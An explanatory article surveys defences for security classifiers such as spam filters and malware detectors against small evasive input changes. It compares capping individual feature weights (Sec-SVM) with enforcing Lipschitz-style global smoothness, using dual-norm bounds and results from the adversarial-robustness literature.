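# Defending classifiers against small input perturbations: protecting influential features or enforcing global smoothness

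## What are the two strategies, and what counts as a small perturbation?

Many security products rely on a detector, a classifier that scores an input and flags it when the score passes a threshold. Detectors sort spam from ordinary email, malicious files from harmless ones, and phishing pages from the sites they imitate. A malware author can alter a file until the detector lets it through, and a small alteration is often enough. Researchers call this evasion and have pursued two broad strategies against it. One protects influential features, the measured properties of an input that change the score a lot when they change. The other enforces global smoothness, which means that the score changes slowly under any small disturbance to any input. The two strategies overlap more than their names suggest, and the choice between them depends heavily on what "small" means.

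### A spam filter and a way past it

For example, SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source spam filter, tests each email against a set of rules, adds up the scores of the rules that match, and declares the email spam if the total reaches a threshold, according to Apache SpamAssassin's *Adjusting Rule Scores*. The default threshold in Apache SpamAssassin's settings template is 5 points. In one worked example, six rules match a message for a total of 1.3 points, and about half of that comes from a rule that looks for three exclamation marks in the subject line.

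Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, write the score of such a filter as g(x) = w·x + b. Here x is the list of feature values, w is the list of weights, w·x is the sum of each value times its weight, and b is a constant that absorbs the threshold. An invented filter with five yes-or-no features and a threshold of 5 is enough to show an evasion:

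| Feature | Weight | Original message | Altered message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase "claim your prize" | 2.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Link to a newly registered domain | 2.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Three exclamation marks in the subject | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| HTML body only | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Word "minutes", common in office email | −1.5 | 0 | 1 |
| **Score** | | **6.0** | **4.5** |

A spammer can get a message past a filter by adding one word. Lowd and Meek studied this trick in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* and noted that very negative weights make a filter easier to evade, since each word with such a weight offsets more of the message's spam words.

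### Four ways to measure a change

A perturbation is the list of differences between the altered feature values and the original ones. Its size depends on how it is measured. *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (2018) names the four measures that attacks usually try to keep small, all written with ℓ. The last two columns below compare a change of 10 to a single feature with a change of 0.1 to each of a hundred features.

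| Measure | Symbol | One feature, by 10 | A hundred features, by 0.1 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of features changed | ℓ0 | 1 | 100 |
| Sum of the absolute changes | ℓ1 | 10 | 10 |
| Euclidean length (root of the summed squares) | ℓ2 | 10 | 1 |
| Largest single change | ℓ∞ | 10 | 0.1 |

The second perturbation is a hundred times larger than the first when measured by the number of features changed, but a hundred times smaller when measured by the largest single change. A detector that withstands every small perturbation under one measure may therefore be fooled by a perturbation that is just as small under another.

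A sparse perturbation changes a few features, each possibly by a large amount, while a dense one changes many or all features by a little. Demontis, Russu and colleagues give the example of a spammer, whose attack is sparse because he wants to change as few words as possible. Someone altering an image may instead prefer to change every pixel slightly, which blurs the image, rather than a few pixels drastically, which leaves visible specks. They model the sparse attacker with a limit on ℓ1 and the dense attacker with a limit on ℓ2. An ℓ1 limit caps the total change across features, so the attacker tends to concentrate it on the few features that most affect the classifier's output. The best distribution of the classifier's weights therefore depends on which norm limits the attacker, and dual norms give the exact relationship.

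Many spam and malware detectors, like the invented filter, use features that can only be 0 or 1. For these detectors, the count of changed features equals the sum of the absolute changes, and the Euclidean length is the square root of the count. The largest single change is always 1, no matter how many features change. A guarantee against changes of up to 0.1 per feature is therefore meaningful for an image but covers no possible attack on such a detector.

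### Why small is not the same as cheap

None of the four measures depends on what the attacker is trying to do. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) gives two examples. A malware author can insert many no-ops, instructions that do nothing, which changes the feature values a lot but leaves the malware working. Removing a single JavaScript tag barely changes the feature values but may break the attack.

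The mismatch arises because the attacker edits a file, but the detector reads a list of numbers extracted from it. A feature-space attack changes the numbers directly. A realizable attack, also called a problem-space attack, changes the file and must leave it working. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) points out that feature extraction generally cannot be reversed, so an attacker who has found an evasive list of numbers still has to construct malware that produces it. Some lists correspond to no file. Tong and colleagues mention a PDF that gains an object but shrinks, which may be impossible in practice.

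It also matters whether a perturbation adds or removes features. In Android malware detection, most features record whether some permission or piece of code is present. *REPLICANT* (2026) contrasts adding a feature, which means introducing the corresponding code, with removing one, which may break something the malware needs. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017) explain in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* that an extra permission does not disturb an app's existing functions, and that an attacker can add code that never runs. Removing a permission limits what the app can do, and one mistake in removing a system call can stop it from working. But if the detector examines only code that the app can reach, adding features requires changing code that executes, which carries much more risk of side effects.

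One response is to weight the changes differently. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek) gives each feature its own weight per unit of change. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) makes the weight depend on direction as well, since removing a digital signature from malware is far easier than adding one from Microsoft. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues, 2026) weights changes to a phishing site by the time they take. A change the operator can make within a day, such as altering the page's HTML, counts as one unit, and a change that takes weeks, such as building up web traffic, counts as four.

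A low-cost feature is one that an attacker can easily set to almost any value. In *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021) identified the low-cost features of Twitter spam accounts, partly by collecting prices from an underground forum. Accounts with names of four characters or fewer sold for about $1,598 on average, compared with $298 for longer names, so they treated name length as low-cost only from five characters up. At the other extreme, Tong and colleagues call a feature conserved if changing it alone would stop the malicious input from doing what it is meant to do.

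*Beyond Robustness* (2021) models an attacker with a budget, a cost for each feature, and a range within which each feature may move. The usual measures of perturbation size are simple cases of this model in which every feature costs 1. If features may take any value, the budget limits how many can change, which is ℓ0. If each feature may move only within a fixed interval and the budget covers all of them, the constraint is ℓ∞.

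All such assumptions are part of the threat model, which states what the attacker knows and which changes the attacker may make. Putting prices on those changes can make a threat model more realistic, but it also requires more estimates that the defender could get wrong. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022), which rejects threat models borrowed from work on images, acknowledges that its approach requires the defender to estimate the attacker's costs, budget and gain from each success.

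### Three meanings of "concentrating on influential features"

In a linear filter, a feature's weight measures its influence. For other models, researchers use the gradient, the rate at which the score changes as the feature changes, or an attribution score such as the Shapley value. The Shapley value averages the difference a feature makes when it is added to different combinations of the other features. Defenders use these measurements in different ways.

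**Capping the influence of any one feature.** Demontis, Melis and colleagues train a linear Android detector with a lower and an upper limit on every weight, so that an attacker has to change more features to bring the score down. The usual yardstick is weight evenness, the sum of the absolute weights divided by the number of features times the largest absolute weight. It runs from 1/d, when one of d features carries all the weight, to 1, when all weights are equal in size. The invented spam filter has an evenness of 0.6. Capping its weights at 1 in either direction raises that to 0.9 and lowers the original message's score to 3.5. With the threshold reset to 2.5, so that the message is over the line by the same one point as before, the added word no longer suffices and the spammer needs a second change. (What the cap does to legitimate mail is a separate matter.)

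A defender can move influence to features that are hard to change. In the spam example, the detector would rely less on wording and more on the age of the linked domain, which takes time to build up. Tong and colleagues apply this idea by holding conserved features fixed when they generate attacks for training. This approach does not require even weights, since a detector that relied almost entirely on two conserved features would score badly on evenness but might still be hard to evade.

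One strategy is to **train hardest against changes to the features that matter most**. It extends adversarial training, in which the defender alters training inputs, within a set budget, to make the current model fail, and then trains the model on them. The budget is usually ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, where δ is the perturbation, the bars stand for one of the measures above, and ε is the limit. *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* (Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues, 2021) replaces this with ‖Ωδ‖ ≤ ε, where Ω is a matrix that rescales the changes before they are measured. In one version, Ω multiplies each feature's change by a number inversely related to the feature's Shapley value. Changes to important features then count for less against the budget, so the model trains against larger changes to them.

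These approaches differ most on a feature that is both influential and conserved, meaning that an attacker cannot change it without breaking the attack. A uniform cap reduces the feature's weight even though the attacker cannot exploit it. The approach built on hard-to-change features would keep or increase that weight. Training by importance alone would prepare the classifier for changes that no working attack contains. Erdemir and colleagues also try a version of this training that leaves such features unchanged.

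### Two ideas inside "global smoothness"

The standard measure of smoothness is the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of the change in output to the size of the change in input. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) defines a function f as globally K-Lipschitz when ‖f(u) − f(v)‖ ≤ K‖u − v‖ for every pair of inputs u and v. The Lipschitz constant is the smallest such K, and it depends on how we measure the size of the input change. For the original spam filter, it is 2.5 if size means the sum of the changes and 7.5 if size means the largest single change. The second value is larger because a perturbation of size 1 can then change all five features by 1 at once.

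Strictly, a bound is "global" if it covers every possible input. A local bound holds only around a particular input, and defenders usually check it on a sample of test data. Chen, Liao and colleagues object that malware and spam drift away from the data a detector was tested on, and that an attacker may deliberately pick an input where the local property fails.

The phrase often carries a second idea, that the bound treats all features alike. The better word for that is "uniform". Liu, Tomioka and Cevher (2019), in *On Certifying Non-uniform Bounds against Adversarial Attacks*, picture the difference for an input with two features. A uniform limit marks out a circle or a square around the input, and a non-uniform one an ellipse or a rectangle, with more room in one direction than the other. The two ideas vary independently:

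| | All features alike | Feature by feature |
|---|---|---|
| **Around one input** | A circle or square within which the decision stays the same | An ellipse or rectangle within which the decision stays the same |
| **For every input** | One Lipschitz constant for the whole detector | A separate limit on how far each feature can move the score |

The two strategies overlap in the bottom right cell. Chen, Liao and colleagues define a property they call stability, which requires that the scores of any two inputs that differ only in one chosen feature differ by at most a constant c, regardless of the feature's two values. This limits the influence of a single feature, and it holds for all inputs. They also define a "small neighborhood" property, which limits how much the score changes when every feature changes by a small amount relative to its normal variation. This property also applies to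 all inputs, but the change that counts as small, measured in raw feature values, differs between features.

For a linear filter, the two strategies overlap completely, because its weights are the same for every input and any cap on them is also a global bound. The disagreement is therefore over whether to enforce smoothness uniformly or set a different limit for each feature. Separate limits can make use of knowledge about what attackers find easy, which uniform smoothness doesn't require, but that knowledge may be mistaken.

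### Terms for testing a defence

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a detector still classifies correctly under a stated attack, so it depends on both the detector and the attack. In an example from Chen, Wang and colleagues, a line dividing four data points has 75% robust accuracy when each point can move within a square. The same line has 50% robust accuracy when one of the points can instead move within a rectangle that reflects the attacker's actual costs.

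A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated budget alters the decision on a given input. Adversarial training alone provides no such proof, as Luo and colleagues note, however well the trained model does against known attacks. A certificate covers only changes within its budget, and an ℓ2 budget may have little to do with the changes a malware author can make.

An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the defence it is tested against. Demontis, Melis and colleagues include a perfect-knowledge attacker who has the training data, the feature set and the trained weights. They do not think real attackers are likely to know that much, and use this case to find an upper limit on the damage an attacker could do.

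## Which strategy does the mathematics favour?

For a linear detector, an exact formula gives the largest score drop that an attacker with perfect knowledge can cause. By this measure, even weights are better against an attacker who changes a few features a lot, and concentrated weights are better against one who changes every feature a little. The better strategy therefore depends on which attacker the defender expects.

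### The worst score drop for a linear detector

When an attacker adds a perturbation δ to an input, the linear score g(x) = w·x + b changes by w·δ, whatever the original input was. The attacker wants to make w·δ as negative as the budget ε allows.

Suppose the budget lets the attacker move each feature by at most ε. Feature i contributes wᵢδᵢ to the change in the classifier's score, and this contribution cannot go below −ε|wᵢ|. The attacker can reach that limit on every feature at once by moving each one by ε against the sign of its weight. The score then drops by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, or ε‖w‖₁.

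Now suppose the budget limits the sum of the absolute changes. Each unit of change lowers the score by at most the largest absolute weight, so the drop cannot exceed ε‖w‖∞. The attacker reaches this bound by using the whole budget on the feature with that weight. If the budget instead limits the Euclidean length of the change, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a bound of ε‖w‖₂.

In all three results, the worst score drop is the budget times the dual norm of the weights, ε‖w‖*. The dual norm ‖w‖* is the largest value of w·δ over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ 1. The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms are each other's duals, and the ℓ2 norm is its own.

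| Limit on the attacker | Most damaging change | Worst score drop | Invented spam filter, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest single change (ℓ∞) | Every feature moves by ε | ε × sum of absolute weights | 7.5 |
| Euclidean length (ℓ2) | Each feature moves in proportion to its weight | ε × Euclidean length of the weights | 3.7 |
| Sum of absolute changes (ℓ1) | Only the feature with the largest weight moves | ε × largest absolute weight | 2.5 |

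These are upper limits that an attacker may not reach in practice. A spammer who can add words but not remove any can exploit only the negative weights, so one change to the invented message lowers its score by 1.5 instead of 2.5.

The dual norm of the weights is also the detector's Lipschitz constant. Capping the largest weight therefore makes the detector smooth under input changes measured in the ℓ1 norm, and keeping the sum of absolute weights small makes it smooth under changes measured in the ℓ∞ norm.

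### A worked example

Suppose a detector flags an input as malicious when the weighted sum of its 101 features is above zero. On malicious inputs, one strong feature averages 1 and each of the 100 weak features averages 0.1. On legitimate inputs, these averages are -1 and -0.1. The weights always sum to 1 so that different weightings can be compared fairly, since doubling every weight would double both the score and the amount by which an attacker can lower it.

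One detector puts all its weight on the strong feature. The other gives the strong feature no weight and each weak feature a weight of 0.01. The table shows their scores on the average malicious input.

| | Strong feature only | Weak features, evenly weighted |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1 | 0.1 |
| Every feature moves by 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| One feature moves by 2 | −1 | 0.08 |

Under the dense attack, both detectors lose 0.2, because the absolute weights sum to 1 in each. This loss is enough to make the weak-feature detector fail, but not the strong-feature detector. Under the sparse attack, the strong-feature detector loses 2 and the weak-feature detector loses 0.02.

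Combining the strong and weak features does not keep the average score positive under both attacks. Suppose the strong feature has weight a and the weak features share the rest evenly. The average score is then 0.1 + 0.9a. The dense attack lowers it to 0.9a − 0.1, which is positive only if a is more than 1/9. Changing the strong feature by 2 lowers it to 0.1 − 1.1a, which is positive only if a is less than 1/11. No value of a meets both conditions.

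However, this conflict depends on the attackers' budgets. If the dense attacker can move each feature by only 0.05 and the sparse attacker can move one feature by only 0.5, both detectors still classify correctly under both attacks. The example also leaves out how real inputs vary around their averages.

### Regularization as a defence against noise

A support vector machine, or SVM, is a common method for learning a linear detector's weights from labelled examples. Each example has a label y, which is +1 if it is malicious and −1 if it is legitimate, and adds a hinge loss of max(0, 1 − y·g(x)). This loss is zero once the example is far enough on the correct side of the decision boundary. Training usually minimizes the total loss plus a penalty c‖w‖ on the size of the weights. This penalty, a form of regularization, is usually meant to stop the detector from fitting chance patterns in the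 training data.

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that the penalty is also exactly the price of a certain kind of noise. Suppose an adversary may disturb the m training examples by δ₁, …, δₘ, as long as the sizes of the disturbances, measured in the dual norm, add up to at most c. If no linear detector separates the training examples perfectly, then for any weights w and constant b:

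worst total hinge loss under the noise = c‖w‖ + total hinge loss without noise

The proof uses the fact that the examples are not separable, so at least one lies on the wrong side whatever the weights. That example's hinge loss is already positive, so any worsening of its score raises the loss by the same amount. The adversary can therefore add c‖w‖ to the total loss by using the whole budget on that example. Splitting the budget cannot add more, because a share α raises an example's loss by at most αc‖w‖ and the shares add up to one.

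If the examples are separable, the adversary may use part of the budget on examples whose loss stays at zero, so c‖w‖ is only an upper limit on the damage. For security, the assumption that all examples share one budget matters more. Xu and colleagues chose it because separate budgets for all m examples could raise the penalty to mc, which they consider too cautious for ordinary noise. But every spammer who alters a message has a budget of his own. The worst loss on a single example is then max(0, 1 − y·g(x) + ε‖w‖*). Here the penalty is inside the hinge, so it adds nothing to the loss for correctly classified examples far from the threshold. Ordinary regularization is therefore similar, but not identical, to a defence against evasion.

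The theorem also covers noise that is larger for some features than for others, as long as the set of possible disturbances is bounded and symmetric. Xu and colleagues point out that using the standard SVM, which penalizes the Euclidean length of the weights, amounts to assuming equal noise in all directions. They recommend studying how the data vary and choosing the penalty to match. The rescaled budget ‖Ωδ‖ ≤ ε of Erdemir and colleagues follows the same reasoning.

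A related result explains why a dense attacker calls for few non-zero weights. Lasso, a regression method that penalizes the sum of the weights' absolute values, typically sets many weights to zero. According to *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010), Xu, Caramanis and Mannor showed that Lasso also solves a robust optimization problem and that its sparsity follows from this robustness. *Understanding Adversarial Training* (2015) gives a version in which the noise may shift every feature's column of training values at once, each by up to the same length.

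### Security against sparsity

Engineers often want many weights to be exactly zero for reasons unrelated to attacks. Such a detector needs less memory and computing time, which matters on phones, and people can interpret its decisions more easily. Demontis, Russu and colleagues used the theorem to show that this preference conflicts with security against sparse attacks. The penalty that matches an ℓ1 attacker is the largest absolute weight, and if it is strong, it drives the weights toward a common size and leaves few at zero. (Sec-SVM, the Android detector with limits on every weight, controls the same quantity directly.)

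As a compromise they propose the octagonal regularizer, named after the shape it traces in two dimensions:

(1 − ρ)‖w‖₁ + ρ‖w‖∞, with ρ between 0 and 1

Raising ρ favours security against sparse attacks, and lowering it produces more zero weights. The theorem of Xu and colleagues implies that this penalty suits an attacker who, up to a scale factor, can change every feature by 1 − ρ and make further changes totalling ρ to any few of them.

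Demontis, Russu and colleagues compared five SVMs that differed only in their penalty. The spam detectors used 200 words as features, and the attacker could add or remove any of them. The PDF malware detectors used counts of 114 keywords, and the attacker could only increase the counts, since removing a keyword may break the file. On both tasks, the SVM that penalized the largest weight lost performance most slowly as the attacker changed more features. The Octagonal SVM did reasonably well while setting far more weights to zero. In a demonstration on one image of a handwritten 9, these two SVMs were harder to fool with a sparse attack than the others. The standard SVM and an SVM whose penalty combined the sum of absolute weights with their squared Euclidean length were harder to fool with a dense attack.

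These results agree with the formula, but each detector learned from only 500 examples, and the researchers chose its settings partly for evenness and sparsity. In the PDF test, the Octagonal SVM resisted the attack better than the standard SVM, although its weights were less even. Evenness is a flawed measure of robustness here because it counts all the weights, including the positive ones, which an attacker who can only add keywords cannot exploit.

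### One reliable feature and many weak ones

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved a theorem about accuracy for the dense side of this conflict. In their model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One reliable feature equals y with probability p, say 0.95, and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

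A single weak feature is almost useless for predicting the label, but the average of all the weak features can be more accurate than the reliable feature. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the average has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches the label more than 99% of the time, compared with 95% for the reliable feature. But an attacker who can change every feature by 0.06, or 2η, can shift the mean of the average to −0.03y while barely changing the reliable feature. The classifier that uses the average is then right less than 1% of the time.

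Tsipras and colleagues proved that this trade-off applies to every classifier. If a classifier's accuracy on unaltered inputs is at least 1 − δ, its accuracy under the attack is at most δp/(1 − p), which is 19δ when p is 0.95. A classifier with 99% accuracy on unaltered inputs therefore has at most 19% under the attack, and one with 96% has at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the reliable feature has 95% accuracy in both cases.

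The reliable feature is right on 95% of unaltered inputs and wrong on 5%, and the factor of 19 is the ratio between the two. A classifier can get the 5% right only by relying on the weak features instead. However, an attacker can alter the other 95% so that their weak features look exactly as they would for the opposite class. The altered inputs are then indistinguishable from the unaltered 5% but have the opposite label and are 19 times as common, so any accuracy the classifier gains on the 5% lowers its accuracy under attack by 19 times as much.

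An ordinarily trained linear SVM is over 99% accurate in this model, but its accuracy falls below 1% under the attack. Adversarial training removes the weak features altogether, because each unit of weight on a weak feature adds η to the average score while the ε‖w‖₁ term subtracts ε, which here is at least 2η. Tsipras and colleagues saw the same pattern in a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 5s from 7s. Adversarial training put weight on only a small number of pixels that were strongly correlated with the label, and accuracy under attack rose from about 15% to 75%. Ordinary training on just the most strongly correlated pixels gave even better robustness, so choosing features worked better than adversarial training in this case.

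Tramèr and Boneh (2019) replied in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that a feature can be called "reliable" only with respect to a specified perturbation. In the same model, a change of 2 reverses the reliable feature but barely affects the sum of the weak features, which averages 300 in the numerical example. They proved that no classifier, linear or not, can do better than guessing when its error is averaged over two attackers, one who moves every feature by up to 2η and one whose absolute changes sum to at most 2. They credit Demontis and colleagues with an earlier version of the trade-off for linear classifiers.

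The model may also be atypical. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that they built it so that no classifier could be both robust and very accurate. Their group later described similar data on which a classifier can be both robust and perfectly accurate, although ordinary training does not find such a classifier.

### Do neural networks learn fragile but useful features?

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues later asked, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), whether real images resemble the model. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number. A feature is useful if f(x) correlates with the label y, so that the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robust if that average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each input. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust, like the weak features in the model.

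To separate the two kinds, they started with an adversarially trained network and CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. For each training image, they took an unrelated image and altered its pixels until it produced the same response in the network's last internal layer as the training image. They then gave the altered image the training image's label. The new images should therefore carry mainly the features that the robust network used. An ordinary network trained on them was partly robust, although its training included no attacks. The table gives accuracy on the original test images, where ε is the maximum Euclidean length of the perturbation.

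| Training | No attack | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on the original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, on the original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, on images matched to the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, on images matched to an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

In another experiment, they gave every image the label of the next class and added a small perturbation that made an ordinary network output the new label. To a person, the whole training set looked mislabelled. A new network trained on it still classified 43.7% of the original test images correctly, against 10% for guessing. When the new labels were chosen at random, accuracy was 63.3%. The perturbations must have contained information that helps to classify real images.

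Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that part of this information may come from faint robust features. A linear classifier restricted to ten robust features reached 23.5% accuracy when trained on the randomly labelled images, but only 6.81% when trained on the set with shifted labels. The 43.7% result is therefore more reliable.

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed perturbations that fooled one network but not others trained for the same task. When the largest pixel change was limited, standard attacks transferred to a new network 52.1% of the time and his 0.8%. He then repeated the shifted-label experiment with his perturbations, and accuracy on the original test images was 2.5%, compared with 23.7% for standard perturbations, so his contained almost nothing useful for classification.

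Nakkiran also trained a network to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, with 10% of the labels wrong. A linear classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel on this task, but changes of 0.01 fooled the network on almost every image. The network had needed a high Lipschitz constant to fit the wrong labels.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accepted that adversarial examples can also come from such bugs. But they claimed that fixing the bugs will not be enough, because useful but fragile features would remain. If the fragile features are useful, smoothing them away reduces accuracy, whereas a smoother network would have lost nothing of value in Nakkiran's black-and-white task.

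Researchers still dispute how useful non-robust features are. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested image sets like those of Ilyas and colleagues with four training methods, three of which used no labels until a final simple classifier. On CIFAR-10, the robust-feature images kept at least 79% of the accuracy that natural images gave under every method, while the non-robust-feature images kept as little as 31% under some. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of training. They also found that the robust-feature images gave only limited robustness against a stronger set of attacks. But those attacks limited the largest change to any pixel, and Ilyas and colleagues limited the Euclidean length of the whole change, so the two results do not directly contradict each other.

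Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, offer another explanation based on superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. The features overlap, so activating one slightly activates others. An attacker can add up many of these small effects, much as a dense attacker adds up many small weights. In toy networks that squeezed 100 features into 20 units, networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced both superposition and vulnerability. For a full-size image network, they could show only that robust training was associated with signs of less superposition, because nobody can yet adjust superposition directly in such a network.

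### What carries over to nonlinear detectors

In a nonlinear detector, the gradient takes the place of the weights, but only for small perturbations. The score at input x after a small perturbation δ is roughly g(x) + ∇g(x)·δ, so the worst drop is roughly ε‖∇g(x)‖*. The advice about sparse and dense attackers then applies to the gradient at that input.

The estimate can fail badly for larger changes. Suppose a detector passes a linear score through the logistic function, which squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. At a linear score of 10, the output is 0.99995 and its slope is about 0.00005. At that slope, lowering the linear score by 12 would reduce the output by less than 0.001, but the output falls to 0.12. A reliable bound must use the largest gradient anywhere within the attacker's reach, and Lipschitz certificates use a bound on the gradient that holds at every input.

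A feature's influence also varies from input to input. If a score contains the product x₁x₂, that term gives x₁ no influence where x₂ is zero and a lot where x₂ is large. An attacker can move x₂ away from zero to make x₁ influential, then change x₁. Capping the influence measured on ordinary inputs may therefore miss the features that matter during an attack.

Xu and colleagues extended their theorem to kernel SVMs, which are linear after a fixed transformation of the input. The penalty then corresponds to noise in the transformed features. Under mild conditions, small Euclidean changes to the input produce small changes in those features, so the penalty also gives some robustness to changes in the original input. With the popular Gaussian kernel, however, the transformed training examples are always separable, and the penalty gives only an upper limit on the damage the noise can do.

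Tramèr and Boneh's theorem shows that the conflict between sparse and dense attackers persists in nonlinear models. They also describe data on which only a nonlinear classifier can resist both attackers separately, and no classifier can resist an attacker who mixes the two kinds of change. In their experiments on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, networks trained against several kinds of perturbation usually had error rates 5 to 10 percentage points higher than networks trained against one. Training the digit network against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks made its gradients less useful to the ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks. This effect, known as gradient masking, made the network seem much more robust than it was, and attacks that did not use gradients cut its accuracy to 52%.

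## Does it help to stop any single feature from mattering too much?

Capping the influence of each feature forces an attacker to change more features, as experiments on spam, PDF files and Android apps confirm. This makes evasion harder only if changing more features takes more effort, and with real apps the extra effort may be very small. The idea began with spam filters that had to cope with missing words and led to Sec-SVM, an Android malware detector with an upper and a lower limit on every weight. Sec-SVM did well against simulated attacks that edited lists of features. But when other researchers altered real apps, every app they managed to produce evaded Sec-SVM.

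### Preparing for missing features

*Nightmare at Test Time* (Globerson and Roweis, 2006) studies what happens when features disappear after training. For example, the word "hurricane" may be a reliable sign of spam in the training emails and then vanish from later ones. Because nobody knows in advance which features will disappear, Globerson and Roweis trained a linear detector for the worst case, in which an imaginary adversary deletes from every training example the K features whose removal most harms the detector's performance.

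Deleting a feature means setting its value to zero. Feature j contributes y·wⱼ·xⱼ to the correct decision, where y is the example's label, and the adversary deletes the K features with the largest contributions. If those contributions add up to s, the worst hinge loss on the example is

max(0, 1 − y·g(x) + s)

This has the same form as the worst loss under an attack with budget ε, except that s replaces ε‖w‖* and counts only features present in the example.

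The invented spam message is one point over the threshold, so its hinge loss is zero. Deleting the phrase "claim your prize" raises the loss to 2.5. In the filter with every weight capped at 1, the worst deletion raises the loss only to 1. For this message, training against deletion therefore favours the flatter weights.

The adversary also deletes words that identify emails as legitimate. This discourages very negative weights, which spammers exploit by adding good words, even though the modeled adversary does not add words.

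Globerson and Roweis compared their method with an ordinary SVM on two collections of email, training on only 50 emails each time. On a public collection with 57 word features, their method made fewer errors even with no words deleted. On emails from one author's mailbox, with 185 word features, it did better until about 20 words were deleted. After that, both methods did no better than always guessing the more common class.

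The deletions in these tests were random, so the results are better evidence about words that go missing by chance than about words that spammers remove deliberately. The researchers also chose K using held-out emails with the same number of deletions as the test emails, which a real defender could not do. Random deletion is milder than the worst case, so the best K can be smaller than the number of features that go missing. For example, when the researchers deleted 50 pixels from images of handwritten 4s and 7s, raising K improved accuracy only until K reached about 25.

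The method also requires a lot of computation. With n training examples and d features, the optimization problem has roughly n × d variables, compared with n + d for an ordinary SVM. Globerson and Roweis considered it feasible for about a thousand examples and a thousand features, but an Android detector may have more than a million features.

### Spreading the weights

Kolcz and Teo (2009), in *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness*, took a simpler approach to spam filters, which was to reweight the features so that the filter spreads its weights as evenly as possible. Later researchers credit them with helping to introduce a measure of weight evenness that looks at the whole distribution of weights and not just the largest one:

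E = 2/(d − 1) × (d − F₁ − F₂ − … − F_d)

Here Fₖ is the share of the total absolute weight held by the k largest weights. E is 0 when one feature has all the weight and 1 when all weights are equal in size. For the invented spam filter, E is 0.67, close to the 0.6 from the simpler measure.

Another way to even out the weights is to train many linear detectors, each on a random subset of the examples and features, and average them. If one detector gives a feature too much weight, averaging reduces that weight, because many of the other detectors were trained without the feature. The average is itself a linear detector, so it takes no longer to run than a single one.

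### Sec-SVM: a limit on every weight

Both approaches even out the weights indirectly. Demontis, Melis and colleagues set the limits explicitly in Sec-SVM, which solves this problem:

minimize ½‖w‖₂² + C × (total hinge loss on the training examples)

subject to lₖ ≤ wₖ ≤ uₖ for every feature k

The constant C sets how heavily training errors count relative to the penalty on the weights. Without the second line, this is an ordinary SVM. The limits on the weights bound how much a sparse attacker can lower the score, as the dual-norm formula predicts. If every weight must lie between -0.5 and 0.5, changing m yes-or-no features lowers the score by at most 0.5m.

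The training algorithm adjusts the weights in small steps. After each step, it moves any weight that has crossed a limit back to that limit. This makes the algorithm fast enough for large datasets.

Tighter limits give more protection but make the detector miss more ordinary malware. Demontis, Melis and colleagues chose the limits that maximized A + λS, where λ sets how much S counts. A is the detection rate, the share of malware that the detector flags, when it also wrongly flags 1% of benign apps. S is the average detection rate as an attacker who knows the detector's exact weights changes one feature, then two, and so on up to a maximum.

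They set λ to 0.01, so a gain of ten percentage points under attack counted as much as a gain of a tenth of a point without attack. They tried upper limits of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 and lower limits of −0.1, −0.5 and −1. They compared the combinations by repeatedly training on four fifths of the training data and measuring A and S on the remaining fifth.

The method allows different limits for different features, but the experiments used the same pair of limits for all of them. Demontis, Melis and colleagues note that it may be very difficult to identify which features are harder to manipulate, so treating them all alike may be better in practice.

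### The Drebin experiment

Demontis, Melis and colleagues tested Sec-SVM on Drebin, a detector light enough to run on a phone. Drebin describes each app with yes-or-no features, such as whether it requests a particular permission, calls a particular sensitive function or contains a particular network address. A linear SVM then uses these features to classify the app.

The dataset had 121,329 benign and 5,615 malicious apps. The researchers kept the 10,000 features, out of more than a million, whose frequency differed most between malicious and benign apps. In each of ten runs, they trained the detectors on 30,000 apps, set aside another 30,000 for simulated attackers who did not know the detector and had to learn from their own data, and used the rest for testing.

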